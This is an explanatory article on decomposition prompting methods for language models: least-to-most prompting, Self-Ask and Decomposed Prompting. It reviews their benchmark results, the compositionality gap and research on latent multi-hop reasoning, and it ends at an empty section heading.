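# Least-to-most prompting, Self-Ask and Decomposed Prompting

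## How does least-to-most prompting solve problems harder than its examples?

Least-to-most prompting, Self-Ask and Decomposed Prompting are methods for getting a large language model to answer a hard question by answering explicit, easier subquestions along the way. Such methods are called decomposition prompting. Three research groups published these three in 2022.

All three methods build on few-shot prompting, in which a user puts a few solved examples, or exemplars, before a new question, and the model continues the pattern without retraining. One exemplar in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) consists of an instruction to join the last letters of "Tim Candace Cecil Misael" and the answer "mell", without the working. In chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, the exemplars also include the intermediate steps, and the model writes out its own steps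 before answering.

Chain-of-thought prompting worked well when a new problem was about as hard as the exemplars, but it often failed when the problem was longer or needed more steps. To address this, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues at Google introduced least-to-most prompting in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They designed it for easy-to-hard generalization, which means solving problems longer or harder than the exemplars, and for a closely related ability, compositional generalization, which means handling new combinations of known parts. For example, a person who understands "jump twice" and "turn left" can also carry out "jump twice and turn left".

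### Two stages

In the first stage, decomposition, the prompt contains examples of problems split into subproblems, followed by the new problem, and the model writes a list of subproblems from easy to hard. In the second stage, a program sends these subproblems back to the model one at a time. Each prompt in this stage contains fixed examples of solved subproblems, the subproblems answered so far with their answers, and the next subproblem. The original problem comes last, so its answer is the final one. The model writes the whole list before solving any of it, whereas some later methods choose the next subquestion after seeing the earlier answers.

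The name comes from educational psychology, where it means helping a student to learn a skill through a progressive sequence of prompts.

Joining the last letters of words is a convenient test because anyone can lengthen the list without changing the rule. The list "think, machine, learning" is decomposed into "think", then "think, machine", then all three words. The first solving exemplar shows how to join the "k" of "think" and the "e" of "machine" into "ke". The second covers all three words, starting with the earlier result "ke" and adding the "g" of "learning" to get "keg".

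The first exemplar serves as a base case and the second as a recursive step. If the list gains a fourth word, "reasoning", the model can repeat the recursive step by adding its last letter, "g", to "keg" to get "kegg". A twelve-word list needs the base case once and the recursive step ten times.

The chain-of-thought version of the second exemplar collects all three letters and joins them at once. Given a list of twelve words, the model must therefore join twelve letters at once, although its exemplars join only two and three. In one failure that Zhou and colleagues print, the model found all six letters correctly for a six-word list but joined them as "teyssy" instead of "teysys".

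The tests used code-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 500 random word lists at each length. Few-shot prompting without intermediate steps scored zero at every length.

| Words in the list | Chain-of-thought, same two lists as least-to-most | Chain-of-thought, eight independent lists | Least-to-most, two exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 79.8% | 88.4% |
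| 8 | 50.2% | 56.8% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 46.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 38.4% | 74.0% |

The first chain-of-thought column is a little unfair to that method because its prompt reuses the overlapping lists that least-to-most prompting needs. Two unrelated lists carry more information, and with them chain-of-thought prompting reached 89.4% at four words and 33.6% at twelve. Eight exemplars helped somewhat more but required a solving prompt of 573 tokens (the word fragments that models read), compared with 123. A better chain-of-thought prompt therefore removes most of the difference at four words but hardly any of it at twelve.

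Least-to-most prompting also became less accurate on longer lists. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% with three solving steps to 74.0% with eleven. Both figures fit a failure rate of two or three per cent at each step, assuming the steps are independent. Most of the errors the team examined occurred in joining letters, such as dropping or doubling one, and an early error carries through to every later step. The method also needed a capable model. With four exemplars, the older code-davinci-001 solved 19.6% of four-word lists and almost none of the twelve-word lists.

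### SCAN, and what the authors supplied

Least-to-most prompting became known for its result on SCAN, a benchmark that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. SCAN pairs commands in a small artificial English with sequences of actions, so "run left and walk" becomes TURN_LEFT RUN WALK. About twenty grammar rules and twenty words generate its more than 20,000 commands. According to *CompoST* (2025), Lake and Baroni found that the recurrent networks of the time succeeded only on test sequences very similar to their training data. In the hardest version of SCAN, the length split, the test examples have longer action sequences than the training examples.

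Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, illustrate the method with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first splits it into four shorter commands and then translates them in order, each with the earlier translations in view:

- "look right" becomes TURN_RIGHT LOOK.
- "look around right" repeats that pair four times.
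- "look around right thrice" repeats the previous result three times, which makes 24 actions.
- "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK.

The full command comes last. By then the model only has to join two finished pieces into a sequence of 26 actions.

On the length split, code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% with least-to-most prompting, 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 16.7% with plain few-shot prompting. The chain-of-thought prompt had the same exemplars for translating commands and lacked only the decomposition, so the comparison isolates the effect of splitting the command fairly well. Weaker models also improved, but their final scores were lower. On a sample of 100 commands, text-davinci-002 went from 0% to 76.0%.

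Zhou and colleagues presented their SCAN result as a solution with "just 14 exemplars", and compared it with specialised systems that train on more than 15,000. The 14 exemplars show how to translate commands, but the method uses another 8 to show how to split them, including patterns as specific as "look around right thrice and walk". The researchers also chose the translation exemplars to cover the whole meaning of SCAN's language. The prompt therefore contains every rule that the test requires, while a system that trains on thousands of commands has to work those rules out.

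The model also did not write out the long action sequences itself. To fit within a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the exemplars used Python shorthand such as "LOOK" * 2, and a script expanded the answers afterwards. This is a minor limitation, since the model expanded such expressions with 99.7% accuracy in a separate test, and the other prompting methods used the same shorthand. The experiment shows that a model given the rules and a recipe for splitting problems can combine them at lengths it has not seen, but not whether it could find the rules or the recipe itself.

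The model made no decomposition errors on the length split, and all 13 of its failures came from the translation stage. In six it miscounted a "twice" or "thrice" that followed "around", and in seven it treated "after" as "and", which puts the two halves of the command in the wrong order.

### When the split is hard to find

The gain was far smaller on GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. Zhou and colleagues merged the two stages into a single response and used one exemplar, which asks how many apples Elsa and Anna have together if Elsa has five and Anna has two more than Elsa. The exemplar first lists two subquestions, how many apples Anna has and how many they have together, and then answers them. The chain-of-thought exemplar has the same working without the list of subquestions.

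Chain-of-thought prompting had already taken code-davinci-002 from 17.06% with plain few-shot prompting to 60.87%. Least-to-most prompting reached 62.39%. The average conceals a pattern that fits the method's purpose:

| Steps in the expected solution | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.68% | 74.53% |
| 3 | 67.29% | 68.91% |
| 4 | 59.39% | 59.73% |
| 5 or more | 39.07% | 45.23% |

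Listing the subquestions slightly lowered accuracy on problems as short as the example in the prompt. Almost all of the benefit came on problems of five steps or more, and the model still failed on more than half of those.

Least-to-most prompting had a clearer advantage on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Accuracy rose from 59.56% with chain-of-thought prompting to 73.42% on numerical questions about American football passages, and from 74.77% to 82.45% on the other numerical questions. According to the paper, this is probably because most DROP questions can be split in an obvious way.

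They explain the weak GSM8K result similarly. They report, without giving a count, that the model could solve almost every problem the method failed on once a person had written the decomposition by hand. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because someone who has split a word problem correctly has done most of the thinking. They concede this when they write "we actually have solved it". Still, the finding suggests that the model could already do the small sums but could not reliably work out which sums to do. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that use extra computation when answering, lists the same risk for decomposition by language models in general. The model may skip a subtask that the problem needs, or add an irrelevant one.

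Decomposition prompts also generalize poorly across domains. A prompt that shows how to split apple-counting problems does not help a model split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", where the useful subquestions are when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. According to Zhou and colleagues, each domain needs a new prompt. Least-to-most prompting scored so high on the last-letter task and SCAN because, in each task, one simple way of splitting the problem covers every case.

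### Dynamic least-to-most prompting

Several of the same researchers then tried the method on language closer to ordinary English. They tested it mainly on CFQ, a benchmark in which a system translates questions about films and people into SPARQL, a database query language. Its test questions combine familiar words and grammatical patterns in ways that differ as much as possible from those in the training questions.

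Drozdov and colleagues identified three obstacles to using least-to-most prompting on CFQ. English sentences, with their passives, pronouns and nested clauses, are much harder to split than SCAN commands. CFQ also uses more than 50 types and relations from its database, too many to show in one prompt. Finally, the meaning of a fragment can depend on the sentence around it. In SCAN, "walk twice" always means WALK WALK, but in CFQ, "a art director" (sic) sometimes means that a person art-directed a particular film and sometimes that the person has that profession. The two meanings need different code.

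Dynamic least-to-most prompting changes both stages. To decompose a question, the model parses it through a series of prompts that identify subclauses, then noun phrases, then verb phrases, which together form a tree. A program uses the tree to select between 4 and 35 exemplars for that question from a pool of 1,000. It first looks for exemplars that share large parts of the tree's structure, then makes sure that some exemplar covers each individual phrase. Finally, the model translates a sequence of increasingly complex questions that leads up to the original. Each is a complete sentence, such as "What was directed by M3", where M3 stands for a name, so the model doesn't have to translate phrases out of context.

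With code-davinci-002, this method averaged 95.0% on CFQ over three test splits. The best earlier system, which had a special architecture and trained on all of the roughly 96,000 training examples, scored 90.9%. Least-to-most prompting drew its exemplars from a pool of 1,000, about 1% of that data. On COGS, a second benchmark that involves translating English into a formal notation, it scored 99.2%, level with the best trained systems.

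Decomposition accounts for only part of this. On a sample of 500 CFQ questions, plain few-shot prompting scored 80.8%, chain-of-thought prompting 87.2% and the dynamic method 94.4%. The first two also used exemplars selected to suit each question, and took a vote over 16 sampled answers. The seven-point gain over chain-of-thought prompting is solid but far smaller than the 83-point gain on SCAN. This suggests that well-chosen exemplars account for much of the accuracy on realistic language.

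The method also still needed a good deal of human preparation. The team wrote the parsing prompts and a matching procedure for each benchmark, picked the 89 exemplars in the COGS pool by hand, and gave 52 database properties readable names. The renaming probably does not explain the lead over trained systems, since on the renamed data a standard trained model scored within one or two points of its published results.

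### SCAN-like tests in 2025 and 2026

These results are from 2022, on models that are long obsolete. No one appears to have published a SCAN score for a frontier model of 2026. The closest test is in *Route-and-Reason* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), where GPT-4o, a model from 2024, split SCAN commands into subtasks and answered them in order. It solved 68% of 200 tasks, and the small Llama 3-8B solved 17%. GPT-4o is much stronger than code-davinci-002, so its lower score probably reflects different exemplars and a different sample of commands. If so, the 99.7% score depended a lot on prompts that fitted SCAN closely.

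Training small models on SCAN still does not solve the length split. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to produce the action sequences and got between 12% and 23% of the long ones exactly right. The best run made mostly small errors. It named 98% of the required actions and matched 92% of the pattern position by position, but only 23% of its sequences had no mistake. A purpose-built system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) scored 99.6% on the full task without training on SCAN examples, but it receives a specification of the grammar, which makes its situation similar to that of the 2022 prompts.

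*What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) also raises doubt about how much SCAN measures. It points out that a SCAN command spells out the actions and their order, so a system only has to carry out a composition, not find one. The researchers built a puzzle in which the model must find the moves that turn a starting grid of digits into a target grid. Their largest model solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out puzzles but 55.3% of those whose moves interact in awkward ways. When the researchers put all but the last move into the input, as SCAN in effect does, the solve rate recovered to roughly the ordinary level. The models had at most 88 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about frontier systems. They do, however, agree with what happened on GSM8K.

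Frontier models have become good at finding sequences of actions. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models 360 new planning problems and checked each plan with a validation program. GPT-3.5 solved none, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best specialist planning program solved 234. Gemini remained competitive on versions of the problems with arbitrary symbols in place of all meaningful names.

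Length still causes errors, even on simple tasks. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 instructions and a few exemplars for one-step lookups in a sequence. All three models' accuracy fell below 50% at 32 items and below 10% at 100 on the number version, but stayed above 65% at 100 on the letter version. Writing out reasoning before answering helps. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was 20.6 points more accurate with low reasoning effort than with none on puzzles about what stands in front of or behind what. On a separate set of very long chains, accuracy at high effort was 94.0% with the original wording and 65.0% with an equivalent one. Those chains also differed in how they presented the facts, so length may not be the only cause.

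Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, still describe language models as unreliable at compositional generalization, and their remedy is close to least-to-most prompting, introduced in 2022. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model inside a harness, a program that decides what text each call to the model receives. The harness keeps the long input outside the prompt and lets the model write code that passes small pieces to new calls. After training only on short tasks, the combined system generalized to tasks 2 to 64 times longer, and its scores on them closely followed those on the short ones. The same model without the harness improved less. As with the growing word lists, each call gets a familiar kind of problem, even when the whole task is far longer than any in training.

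## What is the compositionality gap, and does Self-Ask close it?

A language model may know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his wife, yet fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". This is a two-hop question, because it needs two facts in sequence, and Lennon is the bridge entity that connects them. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues studied such failures in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. Their measure, the compositionality gap, takes the questions whose every hop a model answers correctly and gives the share that it still gets wrong in combined form:

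*gap = P(combined question wrong | every hop right)*

Suppose a model attempts 100 two-hop questions. For 60 of them, it answers both hops correctly when they are asked separately, but it answers the combined question correctly for only 36 of those 60. The gap is the share of the 60 that it fails to combine, which is 24/60, or 40%. The 40 questions where it lacked a fact do not count, so a model can have a small gap and still have low accuracy. For example, a model that had both facts for only 30 questions and combined them correctly on 27 would have a gap of 10%.

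### How Self-Ask works

Press and colleagues proposed Self-Ask as a way to narrow the gap. A few exemplars show the model how to ask and answer follow-up questions before it gives a final answer. Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, use a suitable question about Australian football, which asks how tall the winner of the 2015 AFL Rising Star award is. With Self-Ask, a model would handle it like this:

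1. It writes a follow-up question, asking who won the award.
2. It answers that Jesse Hogan did.
3. It decides whether it needs another follow-up. It does, so it asks how tall Jesse Hogan is.
4. It answers that he is 1.95 m tall.
5. It needs no more follow-ups, so it gives 1.95 m as the final answer.

Self-Ask can put Hogan's name into the next question because it has already answered the previous one, whereas least-to-most prompting would have listed all the subquestions in advance.

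Self-Ask can also use a search engine to help answer the follow-up questions. A program pauses the model after each one, searches for it and adds the results to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. This helps because the full question is often a poor search query. In the football example, searching for the whole question found a page about the award but not Hogan's height, and the model wrongly gave 198 cm. A later search that included his name found the right figure.

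Self-Ask works around the compositionality gap without fixing the underlying weakness. Once the model has written "Jesse Hogan", it only has to answer an ordinary one-hop question, and it never has to find the name and use it without writing it down. Chain-of-thought prompting has the same advantage, although it does not require explicit questions.

### Self-Ask with search, from 2023 to 2026

Press and colleagues also wrote Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-hop questions such as "When did the first prime minister of the Russian Empire come into office?" Shao and colleagues used it and three larger benchmarks to compare prompting methods on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model. The methods that used search retrieved passages from Wikipedia. The same model also judged whether each answer was correct.

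| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 44.8% | 33.9% | 15.8% | 28.0% |
| Chain-of-thought, no search | 50.0% | 44.0% | 28.6% | 60.0% |
| Direct answer, one search | 53.3% | 43.6% | 26.5% | 43.2% |
| ReAct | 61.1% | 45.9% | 37.9% | 40.3% |
| Self-Ask with search | 64.8% | 55.9% | 42.9% | 54.8% |

On every benchmark, Self-Ask scored 11 to 16 points higher than answering directly with a single search. It also beat ReAct, which alternates between reasoning, searching and reading the results. Its lead over ReAct is weak evidence for the value of follow-up questions, because according to Shao and colleagues, the two methods were conceptually similar on these tasks and differed mainly in where they put the retrieved passages. Self-Ask collected them before the original question, while ReAct put them after each search.

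On Bamboogle, chain-of-thought prompting without any search did best. Its lead over Self-Ask was about seven questions, which could be due to chance, but its 32-point lead over direct answers is too large to be. Most of the benefit on Bamboogle came from writing down the intermediate steps.

Searching can also make answers worse. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tree of Reviews* that one irrelevant passage can mislead the next question, and the error then carries through the rest of the chain. One of their examples asks for the 2001 population of the city where Kirton End is located. That city is Boston in Lincolnshire, but a follow-up question about "Boston" could retrieve pages about Massachusetts. When they ran Self-Ask with search on GPT-3.5-Turbo, it scored lower than direct answers without search on all three of their benchmarks, including 15.4% against 27.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.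 With the stronger GPT-4-Turbo, it was slightly behind on one benchmark and about three points ahead on the other two.

Researchers have since trained models to search, instead of showing them how in a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as searches that lead to a correct answer. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code*, report results for both approaches on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Self-Ask got 22.1% of Bamboogle answers exactly right, and 26.1% with a model ten times larger. With the 7B model, three trained search agents, Search-R1, StepSearch and ReSearch, got 36.8%, 40.0% and 42.4%, although Bamboogle was not part of their training data.

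Subquestions can still help. PyRAG, the system Shi and colleagues built, also splits the question, then writes a short Python program that looks up each part and stores each answer in a variable. Without extra training, it scored 41.5% on the same small model, almost twice Self-Ask's score. The variables help prevent mix-ups between names. One of the paper's examples asks whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older, and a search agent confuses the second man with Henry II of England.

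### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

Press and colleagues found that the gap stayed about the same as GPT-3 models grew, up to 175 billion parameters. Later measurements do not support this as a general rule, though some researchers still describe the gap as robust to scale, including Karmim, Martí and colleagues (*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, 2026).

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on four tasks with 100 examples each. In one task, the model must give the birth year of a book's author, and in another, the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. The gains shrank as the models grew, and the gap did not narrow between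 Llama 3 70B and the instruction-tuned 405B model. Scale reduces the gap but, on this evidence, would not close it.

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, had smaller gaps. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek's models it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. These drops are mostly further evidence that written steps help, not that the models became better at combining facts silently.

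The 2022 prompts were questions in plain English. In this experiment, the model received ten solved pairs, such as "The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas" and 1971, followed by a new title. It had to work out the rule as well as apply it, which may have made the gap larger than with ordinary questions.

Unstable recall can inflate the gap too. A model may answer a sub-question correctly once, by luck or because the wording helps, and then fail to recall the same fact inside a longer question. The usual measure counts this as a failure to combine facts. In the invented example, suppose 10 of the 60 qualifying questions depend on facts the model recalls unreliably, and it fails on 8 of them. Excluding those 10 questions leaves 16 failures in 50, which lowers the gap from 40% to 32%.

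In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this objection on questions about dates and the order of events. They asked for each fact in several wordings and kept only the questions whose facts a model gave correctly every time. This stricter check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that would have passed the usual one, but the usual check overstated the failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

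A real failure to combine facts remained, and its rate varied widely between models with about the same knowledge. On questions that needed two facts, Qwen3-8B made no errors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 12% and DeepHermes-3 failed on 47%. Each of these figures comes from 25 questions or fewer. On questions that needed six facts, every model failed at least two thirds of the time. Chain-of-thought reasoning reduced the failures by a factor of three to five.

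Shortcuts distort the measurement in the opposite direction by making models look better at combining facts than they are. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" can answer correctly without knowing the year. To prevent this, they exclude questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in the training text.

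Evidence from inside the network also suggests that models can answer some two-hop questions without first finding the intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the intermediate layers of Llama 3 3B into words. When the model translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish word, which is consistent with the model taking two steps. When it went from a film to its director's birth year, the director's name did not appear, even when the year was right. The model seems to have learned some two-hop links as single facts.

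### How many hops can models take silently?

Latent reasoning is reasoning inside the network, without written steps before the answer. A fair test uses questions that join facts that rarely appear together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" When models had to answer such questions immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model of late 2025, got 60%. Gemini's accuracy fell to 34% with three hops, and every model tested was at or near chance with four.

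These figures are raw accuracy, so they include questions where a model did not know one of the facts. Missing facts probably explain few of the recent models' errors, since Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly. If Gemini knew a similar share of the facts, its compositionality gap was roughly 40%.

Gemini's score also depends on the filler tokens in the prompt, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information about the answer but give the network more room to compute. Without them, Gemini scored 46%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so the test used an improvised workaround that started the model's reply for it and counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected, although the near-chance results on four-hop questions suggest that it had little effect.

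OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani gave 24 improvised prompts to Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the person a capital city's airport is named after. Each longer version of the question replaces a name in the previous version with a description.

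| How the question identifies the capital | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal and had few questions, and a model may sometimes guess the answer without taking every step. Still, Astra was at least as accurate as Sol on all 24 prompts, and accuracy fell steadily with each added hop, as one would expect from a model that mostly takes every step.

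Small models remain far behind. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt contained all the facts: three people's birth years, and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. The model then had to give the birth year of one of the other people. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the best models were right about half the time. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first.

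### Why known facts fail to combine

One explanation is that a model cannot easily combine facts that it learned separately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this by fine-tuning models (training them further) on invented facts. For example, a model learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city named Showing. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, could recall each fact and combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to say where Russ's spouse was born without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance, even though the training data included worked answers to two-hop questions like this one about 450 other couples.

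For Llama 3 8B, the failure partly disappeared when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also shrank when only the first fact was invented. For example, a model that had just learned a fictional person's favourite programming language could sometimes name that language's real creator. Accuracy on such questions averaged about 20%, which no shortcut could explain because the people were invented for the experiment.

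A language model processes text through its layers in a fixed order, so it can use the bridge entity to look up a second fact only if that fact is stored in a later layer than the first. Balesni and colleagues tried to force this order by training earlier layers on the first hop and later layers on the second, but accuracy did not improve. They suggest instead that the model learns a name such as "Hay" in one form as an answer and in another as the start of a question. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then processes it like any other word.

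Training studies from 2026 point to the second hop in particular. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on artificial facts. It could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training, even when the first fact had only appeared alone. It failed when the second fact had only appeared alone. Their explanation is that the lower layers already find the answer to a single-fact question, so the upper layers only learn to pass it on. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to do the second lookup, but they haven't been trained to look up that fact.

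Karmim and colleagues found a similar limit in small models trained on English text about 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97% of one-hop questions but almost no two-hop questions. Adding two-hop statements about some of the people to the training text raised accuracy on new questions about those people to as much as 76%, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% or 2%. Statements that also named the bridge person did not help on their own, probably because they gave the model no practice at identifying that person without writing the name.

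This may explain why invented facts combined with real ones but not with each other. In the programming-language experiment, the second hop was a real fact, such as who created Scala. Such facts probably appear in ordinary text in many indirect ways, while the invented birthplaces did not. No one has checked this directly, because the training data of large models is mostly secret.

It also seems possible to remove the limit. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, closed the gap in a small model by changing only its training data. They repeated each fact with a placeholder in front, so that it sat where the second hop of a two-hop question would be. The model could then combine facts it had never seen combined. This worked only if the training data also kept two-hop examples built from other facts and included those facts in the new format too. Adapting the method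 to ordinary text would be much harder, because the second hop has no fixed position there.

Zhang and colleagues changed the network instead. In their looped design, information passes through the same layers twice, so the layers that look up the first fact can also look up the second. This greatly improved accuracy on questions the model had previously got wrong. Subramani suspects that looping also explains Astra's results, but the claim that Astra uses it comes from press reports. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, cautions that the reports may have misdescribed the technique. He adds that a larger model without loops could also do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

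## What does Decomposed Prompting gain by giving each subtask its own prompt?

In chain-of-thought prompting and Self-Ask, the same few exemplars must show the model both how to split a problem and how to solve each piece. Least-to-most prompting separates splitting from solving, but it fixes the list of subproblems in advance and uses one prompt to solve every kind. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot et al., 2022) gives each kind of subtask its own prompt.

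Decomposed Prompting has three parts. The decomposer is a prompt that gets a language model to write the next subquestion and name the kind of subtask it belongs to. A subtask handler for that kind of subtask then answers the subquestion. The handler can be another few-shot prompt, a specially trained model or an ordinary program. The controller, a simple program, passes questions and answers between the decomposer and the handlers until the decomposer writes an end marker.

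Khot and colleagues compare this to software, where a main program calls functions from a library. A programmer can test a function alone, replace it with a better one and reuse it in other programs, and can do the same with a handler.

### From "Jack Ryan" to "J R"

One of their examples asks for the first letter of every word in "Jack Ryan", joined with spaces. It uses three handlers, named split, str_pos and merge:

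1. The decomposer writes a question asking for the words in "Jack Ryan" and assigns it to split, which returns "Jack" and "Ryan".
2. The controller adds this answer to the decomposer's prompt. The decomposer then asks for the first letter of each word and assigns the question to str_pos. The controller sends str_pos a separate question for each word and collects "J" and "R".
3. The decomposer asks for the two letters joined with a space and assigns this to merge, which returns "J R".
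4. The decomposer writes the end marker, and the controller returns the last answer.

The merge handler doesn't receive the name or the original question, so the examples in its prompt can cover joining in general, including with commas or no separator.

One of Khot and colleagues' three extensions to the basic method lets a handler split its own subtask further. Their main model, text-davinci-002 from the GPT-3 family, was bad at picking out a letter by its position, so the str_pos handler does this in two steps. It reuses the split handler to get a numbered list of the word's letters, then looks up the right number.

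A handler can also call itself on a smaller version of the same problem. To reverse "newspaper, glasses, laptop, bottle", it cuts the list in half, reverses each half and puts the reversed second half first. It keeps halving longer lists until each piece is short enough to reverse with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

A handler can also be an outside tool. For questions about Wikipedia articles, one handler sends the subquestion to a search program, and a model answers it from the retrieved passages. Self-Ask can use search too, but in Decomposed Prompting search is one replaceable handler among several.

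The three methods of 2022 differ as follows:

| Method | When the model writes the subquestions | Who answers them | What the answerer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | All at once, before answering any | The same model, with one solving prompt | Solved examples, earlier subquestions and answers, and the current subquestion |
| Self-Ask | One at a time, after earlier answers | The same model in the same text, with a search engine if wanted | Everything so far, including the original question |
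| Decomposed Prompting | One at a time, after earlier answers | A separate handler for each kind of subtask | The handler's own examples and the current subquestion, plus any passage it needs |

Khot and colleagues used separate contexts to improve accuracy, while later researchers used them to improve faithfulness, which is how well the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer.

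### What the 2022 experiments found

The letter task gives the clearest evidence that separate prompts help. The exemplars showed how to join the first, fourth or last letters of three words, and the test was to join the third letters of up to five words. Decomposed Prompting's accuracy stayed close to 100% at every length, while chain-of-thought prompting became less accurate as the lists grew.

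Khot and colleagues also wrote a chain-of-thought prompt and a least-to-most prompt that spelled out the same procedure, including numbering the letters. Both scored lower than Decomposed Prompting. Since the procedure was the same, the advantage came mostly from teaching each part separately, although the handlers' prompts also contained some extra examples. All the remaining errors occurred in the handlers, such as giving "c" as the third letter of "Nancy".

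List reversal showed something similar with an older model, davinci-001, although the newer text-davinci-002 could already do the task. The exemplars had three to five items, and the test lists had up to ten. Chain-of-thought prompting did not generalize to the longer lists at all, and writing the halving procedure into one long prompt also failed. Decomposed Prompting did much better by applying the halving procedure recursively. Removing one item at a time worked even better on long lists but needed more calls to the model.

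CommaQA-E is a set of multi-hop questions about invented people, films and awards, such as which awards went to films produced by people born in 1910. Decomposed Prompting also beat chain-of-thought prompting on this dataset. On questions that combined known relations in new ways, chain-of-thought accuracy fell. Decomposed Prompting's accuracy rose slightly, because the relations in that test happened to be easier. Using a separate handler for each type of question was only marginally better than using one handler for all of them.

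Part of this advantage came from the model's small context window, which held only about 2,000 tokens. The team had to shorten the CommaQA-E passages to fit even four chain-of-thought exemplars. Separate prompts left room for more examples of each skill. Current models can read far more, so they gain less from the extra room.

Decomposed Prompting tests open-domain questions, which come without a passage to read, using 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. One question asks which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in. The decomposer first asks for the manufacturer, Mack Rides, and then for that company's country. A final handler answers the original question from all the passages the searches found. The paper mainly compares this method with a single search for the whole question.

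Decomposition beat the single search in every setting except Codex (code-davinci-002) on HotpotQA, where the two performed about equally. It helped smaller models on HotpotQA, but those models only answered questions. A GPT-3-sized model still had to write the decomposition because smaller ones could not reliably produce the required format.

Khot and colleagues also report large gains on arithmetic word problems, which came mainly from extracting the answers better, since the problems themselves were not split up. Accuracy rose from 78% to 95% on MultiArith and from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K. The usual scoring of chain-of-thought answers looked for the number after the words "answer is", so a response that ended "8 packs of gum to last him 30 days" counted as wrong even if 8 was correct. Khot and colleagues added a handler, a second call to GPT-3 that read the reasoning and picked out the answer,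 and it recovered correct answers that the old scoring had missed.

Decomposed Prompting takes human work. The letter task alone needs five prompts: the decomposer, the three handlers in the example and a fourth handler that looks up an item by number. For the open-domain questions, the team decomposed 20 training questions by hand. People can reuse a general handler such as split, but someone still has to work out how to divide each new type of problem.

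### How errors accumulate

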